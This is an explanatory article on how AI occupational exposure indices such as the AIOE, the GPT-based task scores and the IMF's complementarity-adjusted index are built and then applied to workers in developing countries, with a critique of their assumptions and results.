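# Measuring how exposed jobs in developing countries are to AI, task by task

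## How an exposure score is built, and what is assumed when it crosses a border

An AI exposure score estimates how far artificial intelligence could do or assist a job's tasks. It is usually one number per occupation, high for accountants and low for roofers. Economists have published competing versions since the 2010s, and governments and international agencies use them to guess which workers may need retraining and which industries will change first. An exposure score is not a forecast of job loss, although people often read it as one.

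Most exposure scores start from descriptions of American work. Sixteen of the 19 core studies that Putka, Voss and Lewis reviewed in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (2026) draw on the US government's database of occupations. Hurulle and Ekanayake (2026), in *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates*, a policy note for the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia, list studies that apply the scores to India, Brazil, Colombia, South Africa, Bangladesh and Nepal, among others. In such countries, the same job title may cover different work than it does in the US, many people work for themselves without a contract, and some have no internet connection. How much of a score still holds there depends on what went into it.

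### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Technologies affect individual tasks within a job. A secretary types letters, keeps a diary, answers the phone and calms down angry visitors. The word processor changed how secretaries typed, but not how they dealt with visitors. So economists break a job into its tasks and judge whether a machine could do each one.

*AI and jobs*, a review of the field by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), sets out the standard model. For every task, a firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine and picks the cheaper. One task cannot substitute for another. A car plant, for example, has to both weld the chassis and fit the brakes. As machines improve or get cheaper, they take over some of the tasks in a job, which displaces labour, and workers keep the rest. But lower costs may also let the firm sell more, which raises its need for people in the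 remaining tasks, and a new technology can create new tasks, such as piloting drones.

Substitution means that AI does work that a person did, and complementarity means that it makes a worker who keeps the job more productive. The World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, call the potential for substitution "automation" and the potential for complementarity "augmentation". The same tool can have either effect, depending largely on how a firm divides up the work. A translation program might replace a translator in one office and let a translator in another take on twice as many contracts.

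### What the job descriptions contain

The American database, O*NET, currently has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements. About 900 of the occupations have detailed profiles. Besides tasks, a profile covers the abilities an occupation needs (such as oral comprehension or static strength), its skills and knowledge, its general work activities and its working conditions. Ratings show how important each task is and how often workers do it.

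Much of the data in O*NET comes from workers. The U.S. Department of Labor collects questionnaires from workers at randomly sampled business establishments, covering about 200 occupations a year. When workers in an occupation are hard to find, O*NET staff ask experts in that occupation instead.

The method suits an economy in which most people work for an establishment. It is much less suited to informal employment, which is work outside labour law, tax or social insurance and includes much self-employment and unpaid family work. A woman who sells vegetables at the roadside in Kampala gets, at best, the task list of an American street vendor. Employment data can also underrepresent informal workers. One well-known exposure study used US wage and employment figures that mainly cover documented workers in the formal economy who are not self-employed.

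Most statistical offices outside the United States code jobs with ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, which is far coarser. Hurulle and Ekanayake count 436 detailed groups and 3,123 tasks in ISCO-08, with 4 to 14 tasks per group, compared with 10 to 30 per occupation in the American database. Orthopaedic surgeons, for example, have their own entry and task profile in the American database, but ISCO-08 groups them with all other specialist physicians. ISCO-08 also gives no weights for the importance of each task, so researchers who score its tasks directly have counted them all equally.

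To assign an American score to an ISCO-08 group, researchers use a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one classification to those of another. The matches are rarely one to one, and merging occupations can change a score even within one country. In work by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, poets and writers had separate exposure scores in one American classification, and the score for writers fell slightly when a coarser American classification merged the two.

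### Scoring abilities: the AIOE

There are two main ways to turn these descriptions into a score. One works through human abilities, and *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) uses it to build the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE).

The score starts from ten applications of AI that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had been tracking. They include image recognition, translation, speech recognition, language modelling, strategy games and video games. Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform judged how closely each application related to each of 52 abilities in the database, which gave a relatedness score between 0 and 1 for every pair. An ability's exposure, A, is the sum of its ten scores, so an ability with a relatedness of 0.5 to all ten applications has an exposure of 5.

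The last step averages the abilities within each occupation:

AIOE(k) = Σ [A(j) × L(j,k) × I(j,k)] ÷ Σ [L(j,k) × I(j,k)]

Both sums run over the 52 abilities j. L(j,k) is the level of ability j that occupation k requires, which Felten and colleagues call its "prevalence", and I(j,k) is its importance there. They divide each rating by the top of its scale (7 for level, 5 for importance) so that both count equally. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 and a level of 4.88, so its weight is about 0.63. Static strength has a level of 0, so its weight is 0. They then standardise the results to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a negative score means below-average exposure.

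The division in the formula greatly changes some occupations' rankings. Without it, surgeons come third on the list, because their work uses a very wide range of abilities and each adds to the total. Dividing moves them down to 387th, close to the average. Physicists, who rely on a narrower and mostly cognitive set of abilities, drop from fourth to 61st but stay well above average.

An occupation's AIOE score depends on its mix of abilities, and cognitive ones count most. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries top the ranking, and dancers come last. Nobody judged specific tasks to produce the scores. The index is fairly close to a measure of how much an American occupation resembles desk work. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it gives no direct information about what someone with the same job title does in another country. Felten and colleagues say they are "agnostic"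 about whether AI will replace or augment labour.

### Scoring tasks: could a language model halve the time?

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which later appeared in *Science*, scored tasks directly. They were interested in large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Raters gave each task one of three labels:

- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
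- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through an ordinary chat window, can cut the time by at least half at the same quality.
- E2, exposure with extra software: the model alone cannot do that, but software built on top of it could.

Each occupation gets three scores based on its task labels. The lowest, α, is the share of its tasks labelled E1. The middle score, β, adds half the share labelled E2, and the highest, ζ, adds all of it. Core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones. For example, a hypothetical shopkeeper has five core tasks. Writing orders to suppliers is E1, planning stock is E2, and serving customers, filling shelves and handling cash are E0. This gives an α of 0.20, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.40.

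Across American occupations, the human raters' scores averaged 0.14 for α, 0.30 for β and 0.46 for ζ. About 70% of the ζ figure therefore depends on software that the raters had to imagine. Imagining that software was reasonable for American firms in 2023, but it is a bolder assumption for a place where few firms buy business software, or where nobody has built any in the local language.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. Their human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations and often judged work they had never done. GPT-4, which supplied a second set of labels, was sensitive to the wording of the instructions, and its labels agreed with the human ones about 66% of the time on the middle score. Barbers scored fairly high on exposure, which the paper attributes to not weighting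 tasks by their importance to the job. The scores also don't separate substitution from complementarity, since a task that takes half the time could mean half the staff or twice the output.

An exposure score from 2023 is also out of date, because current models can do a good deal more than the models of that year. Hurulle and Ekanayake cite estimates by Dominski and Lee (2025) that about 50% of a customer service representative's tasks were exposed to the models of late 2022, and about 80% to the models of two years later.

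### From an occupation to a country

Once every occupation has a score, the exposure of a whole country is simple arithmetic:

exposure(c) = Σ share(o,c) × score(o)

The sum runs over occupations o, and share(o,c) is the fraction of country c's workers in occupation o. The shares come from a household survey, which records people's occupations and pay but rarely their tasks. The last term, score(o), is a fixed score, which assumes that an occupation is equally exposed in every country. A country-specific score, score(o,c), could differ between countries.

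In an invented example with three occupations, half the workers in country A are clerks, and most in country B are farmers. The fixed scores are β scores from country A, the richer country, including 0.30 for shopkeepers.

| Occupation | Fixed score | Share in A | Share in B | Contribution in A | Contribution in B | B with a local score for shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.60 | 50% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
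| Shopkeepers | 0.30 | 30% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Farmers | 0.10 | 20% | 60% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Whole country | | | | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

With fixed scores, A's exposure is 0.41 and B's is 0.21. The whole gap of 0.20 comes from the mix of jobs, because the method treats workers with the same job title as having the same task content (the mix of activities they perform) in A and B.

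Now suppose someone observes shopkeepers in country B and finds that they bargain with suppliers face to face at the wholesale market instead of writing to them, which makes the task E0. Changing the rating of this one task lowers the shopkeeper's score from 0.30 to 0.10 and country B's measured exposure from 0.21 to 0.15, a drop of more than a quarter. The gap with A widens to 0.26.

In general, the difference between B and A has two parts:

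- job mix: Σ [share(o,B) − share(o,A)] × score(o), here −0.20
- task content: Σ share(o,B) × [score(o,B) − score(o)], here −0.06

An error in an occupation's score affects the national figure in proportion to the number of people in that occupation. If the clerks' score were wrong by 0.20, country B's total would move by 0.02; the same error for farmers would move it by 0.12. Farming is also where an American score is hardest to trust. Hurulle and Ekanayake think it more defensible to assume comparable tasks for software engineers than for farmers, whose work depends on local growing conditions, access to technology and the surrounding production system. They raise the same doubt about paediatricians, who may face very different patient loads and equipment in a developing Asian country. The assumption is uncertain even for software, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that the work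 of an IT developer in India may differ substantially from that of one in the United States.

A score based on American jobs can also understate exposure elsewhere. A clerk in an office that never computerised its records may spend more of the day on drafting and copying than an American clerk does, and a language model could in principle help with much of that. Exposure scores of this kind don't account for whether the office has a computer to run the model on.

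The database has the same problem on a smaller scale within the United States. Eloundou and colleagues point out that one of its standard activities, "execute sales or other financial transactions", applies both to casino cashiers, who cash cheques in person, and to online merchants, who e-mail confirmations. If one phrase can cover such different work in a single economy, people with the same job title are unlikely to do the same work across a hundred economies.

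Researchers assume that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country mostly because they lack better data. Nearly every country has a survey that records occupations, but only a few, including the United States, Germany and Italy, regularly update detailed information on tasks. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) says earlier occupation-level estimates do not vary across countries, and offers country-specific estimates instead. These rely mainly on skills surveys, which ask workers what they do at work. Such surveys include PIAAC, which covers mostly richer countries, and STEP, which covers urban areas of poorer ones.

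### Why exposure predicts neither job loss nor job gain

Even with correct task lists for every country, an exposure score would not be a forecast. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (February 2026), a research brief on these indicators, explains why and says governments should not use them to forecast job losses.

The most important omission from an exposure score is probably cost. The score reflects what AI could do, regardless of wages or the price of adopting the technology. A firm may keep a worker whose task is technically easy to automate because the worker is cheaper. The brief makes this point in general terms, but it should weigh more in poorer countries, where wages are lower and a software subscription may well cost the same as in New York. The score also leaves out demand. If AI makes a service cheaper and customers buy much more of it, employment in a highly exposed occupation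 can grow.

Task lists also describe work as firms organise it now. The ILO brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics. No machine could align keys and repair ribbon mechanisms, so a task-by-task score would have put these workers at low risk, but their work disappeared when offices stopped using typewriters.

The available evidence on employment does not support exposure as a predictor either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a study of South Korea by Baek and Lee (2025), who found that, if anything, occupations with higher scores on an earlier version of the AIOE had higher employment. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for other variables.

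Researchers disagree about what a high exposure score means. Eloundou and colleagues say their score does not distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them, yet the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues lists it among measures of AI's potential to replace labour. Felten and colleagues also leave open whether exposure means help or replacement, and Fossen and Sorgner (2019) used an earlier version of their index as a measure of complementarity. Newspaper readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "highly exposed" alone whether the writer means that AI could help workers, replace them, or do either.

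The ILO brief compares seven measures by correlating each with wages across American occupations. Besides the two already described, it includes five others. Frey and Osborne (2017) asked machine-learning experts which occupations computers could take over and trained a classifier on the answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) used crowdsourced ratings of how well work activities suit machine learning. Webb (2020) and Septiandri and colleagues (2024) matched the text of AI patents to task descriptions. Gmyrek and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score the tasks in ISCO-08 for the ILO's own index.

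| Measure | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | −0.07 |
| Septiandri and colleagues | 0.18 |
| Webb | 0.27 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | 0.28 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.54 |

Some of this spread is justified, because Frey and Osborne wrote before generative AI and assumed that machines would remain unable to do creative and social work. They therefore found the risk in low-paid routine jobs. But the five measures designed around AI capabilities or AI patents still range from 0.18 to 0.54, and all seven measures cover the same country, which has the best task data.

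Poorer countries have a smaller share of workers in the professional and managerial occupations that pay best in the United States. When the same occupation scores are used in every country, scores that rise with American wages therefore tend to make poorer countries look less exposed, and scores that fall with those wages tend to make them look more exposed, whatever their workers actually do.

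## American scores applied to household surveys in 25 countries

World Bank economists have twice combined American scores with employment data from developing countries. In 2016 poor countries looked more at risk from automation than rich ones, but in 2025 they looked less exposed to AI. Ethiopia had the highest share of automatable jobs in the 2016 chart, at 85%, and the lowest average exposure of the 25 countries in the 2025 study. Most of this reversal probably comes from the choice of score. The 2016 analysis used Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which tend to be highest for low-paid American jobs, while the 2025 study used the AIOE, which tends to be highest for well-paid ones.

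### The 2016 forecast

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* took the probability of automation that Frey and Osborne had given each American occupation and averaged it over each country's workers. The average for the developing world was about two-thirds. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, quotes raw figures of 57% for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 69% for India, 72% for Thailand, 77% for China and 85% for Ethiopia.

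These figures reflect only what is technically feasible. New technologies have usually reached poorer countries later, so the World Bank team also made an estimate adjusted for how long earlier technologies had taken to spread. This lowered Ethiopia's figure to about 45%, according to Brookings' *May Day and the future of labor in Africa*, while the OECD figure changed much less. After the adjustment, some African countries had lower shares than the OECD. The chart's title also mentions lower wages, but its note describes only the adjustment for adoption lags. Ethiopia's 40-point drop therefore came from a single assumption about the speed of adoption, not from new data on Ethiopian jobs.

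Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, quoted the raw figures for Ethiopia, India and China in a 2016 speech, according to Devex's *What can developing countries do to prepare for the automation shift*. The World Bank's own report, however, said that most developing countries did not need to worry about large net job losses in the short term.

*Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation* compares the World Bank's raw shares with estimates by the consultancy McKinsey for the nine countries that both covered. The World Bank's figures are about 20 points higher on average, and the two sets share only about 12% of their variance. For example, Ethiopia is 16 points above India in the World Bank's figures but two points below it in McKinsey's.

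Frey and Osborne had put 47% of American jobs at high risk within about a decade. Six years later the economists Coelli and Borland (2019) called the predictions "anything but accurate". The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* looked back over a decade in 21 countries and found that employment had grown in all of them. It grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones, so the risk ratings gave some indication of which jobs would grow more slowly. But countries with higher automation risk in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards. These results don't directly test the forecast for Ethiopia, but they are a reason to trust exposure scores more for comparing jobs than for comparing countries.

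### How a worker in Ethiopia gets an American score

Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025), in *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, applied the AIOE to labour force surveys from 2014 to 2023. The surveys cover about 3 million workers and represent countries with 3.5 billion people, or around 45% of the world's population. Four of the countries are low-income, 12 lower-middle-income and seven upper-middle-income. The United States and Chile are there for comparison, and China is not included. The matching has four steps:

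1. Take the published AIOE score of each American occupation.
2. Convert the American occupation codes to ISCO-08 with a crosswalk from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics.
3. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 100.
4. Give every worker aged 15 to 64 the score of their occupation, and average the scores using the survey weights.

On the new scale, dancers score 0, knitting machine operators about 25, bus drivers about 50, medical records technicians about 75 and financial managers 100. Dancers get 0 because every other occupation scores higher. The AIOE has no natural zero, although the paper describes 0 as no exposure and 100 as full exposure. An occupation with average exposure on the original American scale scores about 63 on the new one, not 50.

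The numbers are not percentages of workers either, although the paper sometimes treats them that way. Its conclusion says that "more than one in two workers" in high-income countries, "62 percent", are exposed, but 62 is the average worker's position there on a scale from dancers to financial managers.

Demombynes and colleagues match occupations at the four-digit level, the most detailed in ISCO-08, while some earlier work used broader groups. Their data contain 572 occupations at this level, compared with 49 at the two-digit level. ISCO-08 has only 436 detailed groups, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Detailed codes matter most in farming. Nearly half of American agricultural workers in the data are production managers. In the low-income countries, 31% are subsistence farmers who grow crops and keep animals, and another 16% are crop labourers. The average score in agriculture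 is therefore 41 in the United States and 27 in the low-income countries.

The paper cites this gap as grounds for some confidence. The gap does show that detailed codes pick up differences that broad ones would hide. But the score for subsistence farmers still comes from whichever American occupation the crosswalk matches to them, and few Americans farm for subsistence.

### Results by country

In the paper's headline figures, average exposure rises with national income. The table below gives averages calculated from the paper's country figures, counting each country once.

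| Income group | Average worker | Simple average of countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 37 | 45 | Ethiopia, 36 | The Gambia, 53 |
| Lower-middle | 44 | 48 | Tanzania, 39 | Mongolia and Zambia, 54 |
| Upper-middle | 49 | 51 | Indonesia, 45 | Georgia, 56 |
| High | 62 | 58 | Chile, 53 | United States, 62 |

The headline figures weight countries by population. Ethiopia has far more people than the other three low-income countries combined, so the low-income figure of 37 mostly reflects Ethiopia. Sierra Leone and The Gambia, at 51 and 53, score well above India, at 43. When each country counts equally, the gap between low-income and upper-middle-income countries shrinks from 12 points to 6.

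Some of the country figures look odd. Gambian workers with no education average 51, while American workers average 41 with no education and 49 with secondary education. It seems implausible that unschooled Gambians do work more open to AI than American high-school graduates do. The paper does not explain this result, which may arise because many of these Gambians are small traders whose codes match American sales or management jobs.

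### Differences by sex, age and education

Every worker in an occupation has the same score, so two groups can differ in average exposure only if they hold different jobs. This is true of women and men, graduates and people who never went to school, and whole countries. The paper's regressions show this by comparing workers in the same broad occupation, such as professionals or clerks, while holding industry, employment status, country and the other characteristics fixed.

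| Difference in exposure, in points | All workers, no controls | Low-income, with controls | Lower-middle, with controls | Upper-middle, with controls | High-income, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-secondary minus no education | 36 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Urban minus rural | 16 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Age 35–64 minus age 15–24 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Women minus men | 3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

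Education has by far the largest raw gap, but it almost disappears when workers are compared within the same broad occupation group. Educated people are more exposed because they become professionals, managers and clerks. A comparison within the same detailed occupation would have shown no differences at all. The remaining differences in the table come from the detailed jobs people hold within each broad group. For example, among a country's professionals, more of the men may be engineers and more of the women may be teachers.

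The same arithmetic explains why graduates score similarly in very different economies. Workers with post-secondary education average 67 in Ethiopia and 70 in the United States. The two countries differ mainly in how many such workers they have and in the jobs everyone else does. The method can't show whether an Ethiopian graduate's working day resembles an American's.

The finding that women are more exposed than men also depends on the country. In Egypt women average 63 and men 48, but in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan men score four or five points higher than women. *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, the same authors' World Bank summary for a wider audience, limits the finding to high-income and upper-middle-income countries. Age makes little difference to exposure outside the richer countries.

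With the other characteristics held fixed, self-employed workers score about four to seven points higher than paid employees in low-income and middle-income countries. This can only mean that self-employed people hold somewhat different detailed occupations, because the surveys contain no information on tasks and a self-employed tailor gets the same score as a tailor in a factory. Demombynes and colleagues read too much into the result when they say it suggests a large difference in "task structure" between the two groups.

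### Electricity and internet access

Access to electricity is the only factor in the analysis that can vary between people with the same occupation. Demombynes and colleagues used household access and assumed that people with electricity at home also had it at work. Some surveys had no question about electricity. For those, they counted everyone as connected if the country was fully electrified, and otherwise predicted access from a worker's location, industry and education, using data from similar countries in the region.

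By this measure about 41% of workers in low-income countries have no electricity, compared with 5% in lower-middle-income ones. In low-income countries the share is 51% in rural areas and 9% in towns. Access is probably worse than these figures suggest, because some connected households have power that often fails or costs too much to use. About 760 million people worldwide have no electricity, or 1.2 billion if those with an unusable supply are included.

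These figures don't change the exposure scores. They show how many workers in each exposure band lack electricity at home, which is useful but only a rough guide to whether someone could use AI at work. A trader without electricity at home might charge a phone at a kiosk, and a clerk with it may have no computer in the office. The calculation doesn't include internet access. The paper only cites national figures, such as the 27% of people in low-income countries who use the internet.

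### Caste in India, with three indices

Because the choice of score can turn Ethiopia from the most threatened country into the least exposed, it makes sense to run several scores on the same workers. Mishra (2026) did this for India in *The Privilege of Exposure*, using data on about 83,000 employed graduates from the country's 2025 labour force survey. The three scores were the AIOE, the β score of Eloundou and colleagues, and the ILO's 2025 index, which needs no American crosswalk because it is based on ISCO-08 task descriptions and Polish task data.

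The survey records whether a household belongs to the Scheduled Castes (groups once called untouchable), the Scheduled Tribes (indigenous communities), the Other Backward Classes or none of these, a category that is mostly upper-caste. Mishra compared graduates within the same district, adjusting for age, sex and whether they lived in a town. Scheduled Caste graduates were 0.24 to 0.27 standard deviations less exposed than upper-caste graduates, depending on the index, and Scheduled Tribe graduates were 0.31 to 0.37 less exposed.

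Part of the gap comes from graduates who do farm or elementary work, such as labouring on building sites. About 25% of Scheduled Caste graduates and 32% of Scheduled Tribe graduates do such work, compared with 12% of upper-caste graduates. The rest comes from differences in the office jobs that graduates hold. For example, 5.3% of upper-caste graduates are software developers, compared with 2.1% of Scheduled Caste graduates. The caste gaps are smaller in the public sector, where India reserves posts for disadvantaged groups.

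The relationship between exposure and pay depends on the index. Among salaried graduates, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure on the AIOE or β is associated with about a fifth higher pay. The ILO index shows no clear linear relationship, because pay rises with exposure for most jobs but falls among the most automatable clerical ones. Mishra expects AI to widen the caste earnings gap, since upper-caste graduates hold more of the well-paid exposed jobs. That follows only if AI raises earnings in those jobs. The pay gap between software developers and labourers is not evidence that it will, and the AIOE does not measure whether AI would help workers or replace them, a distinction economists at the International Monetary Fund have tried to make.

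Mishra responds to the concern that Indian and American jobs differ by noting that the ILO index uses no American task data and that the three indices rank occupations similarly. The AIOE and β have a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order, and each correlates with the ILO index at 0.81 to 0.83. Mishra adds that this is almost exactly the range found in Europe.

The correlations are less reassuring than they seem, because they compare scores across 130 occupation groups and use no data from Indian workers. India's occupation codes match ISCO-08 one to one at this level of detail, so European data should give much the same result whatever Indians do at work. Agreement between the indices does make it less likely that the caste gap comes from a quirk of one of them. But if Indian accountants work differently from both American and Polish ones, none of the three indices will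 reflect the difference.

Job titles can also mislead. The survey records 5.1% of upper-caste graduates as managing directors or chief executives. That is a high share, and many of them may run small family firms, but they still receive the scores for American executives under the AIOE and β.

Mishra considers Indian and American tasks least likely to match in information technology jobs, so as a further check drops those jobs. The Scheduled Caste gap falls only from 0.24 to 0.21. Hurulle and Ekanayake, however, count software among the jobs where a match is safer to assume, and no one in this exchange has data on what Indian software developers do. The direction of the caste gap is still probably right, because reversing it would require Indian farm and building work to be about as exposed to AI as Indian office work.

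### When a fixed score is good enough

The main argument for fixed scores is that researchers can apply them to any country with a survey that records occupation codes. The results are also easy to compare, because any difference between two countries comes from the number of people in each job. When a better index appears, researchers can switch to it without surveying workers again.

The method is also fairly transparent. *Reproducibility package for The Exposure Of Workers To Artificial Intelligence* (Langbein, Demombynes and Weber, 2025) includes the code, the AIOE scores and the crosswalk, and a World Bank team has reproduced the results. However, outsiders can't rerun the 25-country study, because none of the code runs without the harmonised surveys, which are open only to World Bank staff and consultants. Mishra has published the Indian crosswalk and the code that builds the scores.

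Hurulle and Ekanayake, however, question whether a fixed score, which is the same in every country, suits paediatricians. Suppose an American paediatrician spends a third of her day on notes, referrals and letters to insurers, while one in a crowded district hospital in a developing Asian country examines 80 children and writes very little. A program that drafts notes would save the American far more time. But the doctor in the district hospital may have no specialist to call, so a program that assists with diagnosis could help her more.

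Demombynes and colleagues accept that using American descriptions is a weakness. They expect the same occupation to involve more sophisticated work in the United States, so they call their results for poorer countries a likely upper bound. The example of the two paediatricians shows why it is uncertain whether the results are an upper bound.

Applying American scores to other countries is less of a problem when the scores being compared are far apart. Payroll clerks score 95 and roofers 10, and no plausible difference in local tasks would reverse that order. Comparisons between countries are much less reliable. If farmers are half of a country's workers and their score is wrong by 10 points, the national average is wrong by 5, which is as large as the gap between lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) attributes most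 of the gap between rich and poor countries to workers doing different tasks within the same occupation.

Hurulle and Ekanayake would have researchers keep using American data where nothing better exists, but they would like national statistical offices to collect task data regularly. Since that is slow and expensive, they suggest starting with a few industries or occupations, where researchers could record what workers do and compare it with the American task lists.

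## The IMF's attempt to separate help from replacement

Judges and office clerks both have high AIOE scores, but few people expect courts to let AI sentence defendants. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tried to capture this difference in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*. They left the AIOE unchanged and gave each occupation a second number, θ (theta), for its potential complementarity with AI.

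The IMF based θ, its measure of how likely AI is to help workers rather than replace them, on the conditions people work in. Where a mistake could kill someone, or a lawyer has to persuade a jury, its researchers expected society to keep a person in charge and AI to become that person's tool. They did not derive θ from tasks, as the ILO does when it separates automation from augmentation, because they thought it too hard to say which tasks AI could do unsupervised.

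### Eleven working conditions and one measure of training

O*NET rates occupations from 0 to 100 on 57 "work contexts", such as noise, deadlines and contact with angry people. Pizzinelli and colleagues used their own judgement to pick 11 of these and sort them into five components. They reversed the rating for automation, so that jobs that are already automated score low. For the sixth component, they took the job zone, a five-step scale of the education, training and experience an occupation requires, and multiplied it by 20. The ratings for a judge and a clerk in this table are invented.

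| Component | What goes into it | Judge | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions; public speaking | 80 | 50 |
| Responsibility | For other workers' results; for others' health and safety | 45 | 40 |
| Physical conditions | Work outdoors; physical closeness to others | 30 | 30 |
| Criticality | Consequence of error; freedom to decide; frequency of decisions | 90 | 45 |
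| Routine | Degree of automation (reversed); how unstructured the work is | 75 | 35 |
| Skills | Job zone × 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Average ÷ 100 = θ | | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A component is the simple average of its ratings, and θ is the simple average of the six components, divided by 100. In the real data θ runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. The complementarity-adjusted index, or C-AIOE, then lowers an occupation's exposure as θ rises:

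C-AIOE = AIOE × [1 − (θ − 0.31)]

If the judge and the clerk both have an AIOE of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's C-AIOE is 0.90 × 0.61 = 0.55 and the clerk's is 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.82. Pizzinelli and colleagues interpret a higher C-AIOE as a greater risk of replacement. The reduction from AIOE to C-AIOE ranges from zero for the hand cutters to the maximum possible, 47%, for the oral surgeons.

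Simple averaging gives some ratings more weight than others. The job zone is its own component, so it makes up a sixth of θ, while the consequence of error shares a component with two other ratings and makes up an eighteenth. Long training therefore protects an occupation three times as much as the danger of a mistake does, which I would not have guessed from IMF economists' description of the index.

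The sign of the correlation between θ and exposure also depends on the job zone. Across occupations, θ and the AIOE have a weak positive correlation of 0.17, which becomes −0.21 without the job zone. Pizzinelli and colleagues concluded that no single component drives their results, but they also found that professionals would drop well down the ranking without the job zone. Professionals matter a great deal in the IMF's comparison of rich and poor countries.

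Another weakness is that the formula cuts exposure by a percentage, although the AIOE has no natural zero. Setting the zero lower makes every AIOE score larger, so the same θ takes more points off. On the original standardised scale, where below-average scores are negative, the formula would raise those scores.

### Results for six countries

Pizzinelli and colleagues matched both scores to labour force surveys from 2018 to 2022, leaving out the pandemic years. For most results, they sorted occupations by whether their AIOE and θ were above or below those of the median occupation. The British and American totals for exposed jobs in the next table come from a follow-up paper, *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), and the split within those totals is calculated by subtraction.

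| Share of workers, % | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about 37 | 32 | about 31 |
| United States | about 30 | 30 | about 40 |
| Brazil | about 20 | about 20 | about 60 |
| Colombia | about 20 | about 20 | about 60 |
| South Africa | about 20 | about 20 | about 60 |
| India | 14 | 12 | 74 |

The 2023 text also puts 51.9% of British and 49.8% of American workers in highly complementary occupations. Those figures seem to include low-exposure jobs. If they counted only exposed jobs, about 80% of American workers would be in exposed jobs, but the same paper puts the share at 68% for women and 51% for men.

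Before the adjustment, the UK and the US are clearly more exposed than the other four countries. With the C-AIOE, the gap almost closes for Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. Many of the extra exposed workers in the UK and the US are managers and professionals, whose scores the formula cuts most. Nearly 30% of British workers are professionals, compared with under 10% in India and South Africa. India stays well below the rest because so many Indians farm, and farming already has a low AIOE.

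Within countries, exposed jobs with low complementarity are about as common among low earners as among high earners. The best-paid workers hold most of the exposed jobs with high complementarity, especially in the four emerging economies. If the index is right, workers at all pay levels in Brazil or India risk being replaced, while the gains go mainly to the best paid.

Some workers in exposed jobs with low complementarity could move to exposed jobs with high complementarity. Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility*, found that graduates in Brazil and the UK often make this switch, while people without degrees make it less often. In Brazil, about a fifth of formal workers who left a high-exposure occupation for a low-exposure one also ended up in informal work. These patterns come from years when AI had displaced few people.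 If many clerks lost their jobs at once, they might find high-complementarity jobs harder to get.

### The global figures of January 2024

Cazzaniga and colleagues extended the categories to more than 120 countries, using ILO employment data. Their main finding was that almost 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI.

| Share of workers, % | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
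|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 40 |
| Emerging economies | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 74 |

Three months earlier, Pizzinelli and colleagues had warned that the AIOE was "not apt to provide a headline figure" of how many workers are exposed. It only ranks occupations. With the cut-off at the median, about half of all occupations count as exposed whatever AI can do, and the 40% is the share of workers in that half. It would not change if AI became twice as capable in every job.

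The cut-off also makes the classification of jobs near the middle unstable. The 2023 paper puts surgeons in the low-exposure group, while the 2024 note lists them as having high exposure and high complementarity.

The averages for low-income countries hide wide variation, with the low-exposure share ranging from 54% to 96% across countries. In at least one low-income country, 35% of workers fall into the group with high exposure and high complementarity, well above the average for advanced economies. It is unlikely that so many of them are lawyers and executives. As with the Gambian scores, part of the explanation may be that small traders are coded as managers, the broad group with the highest average θ. A stallholder with no employees would then be scored as if they supervised staff.

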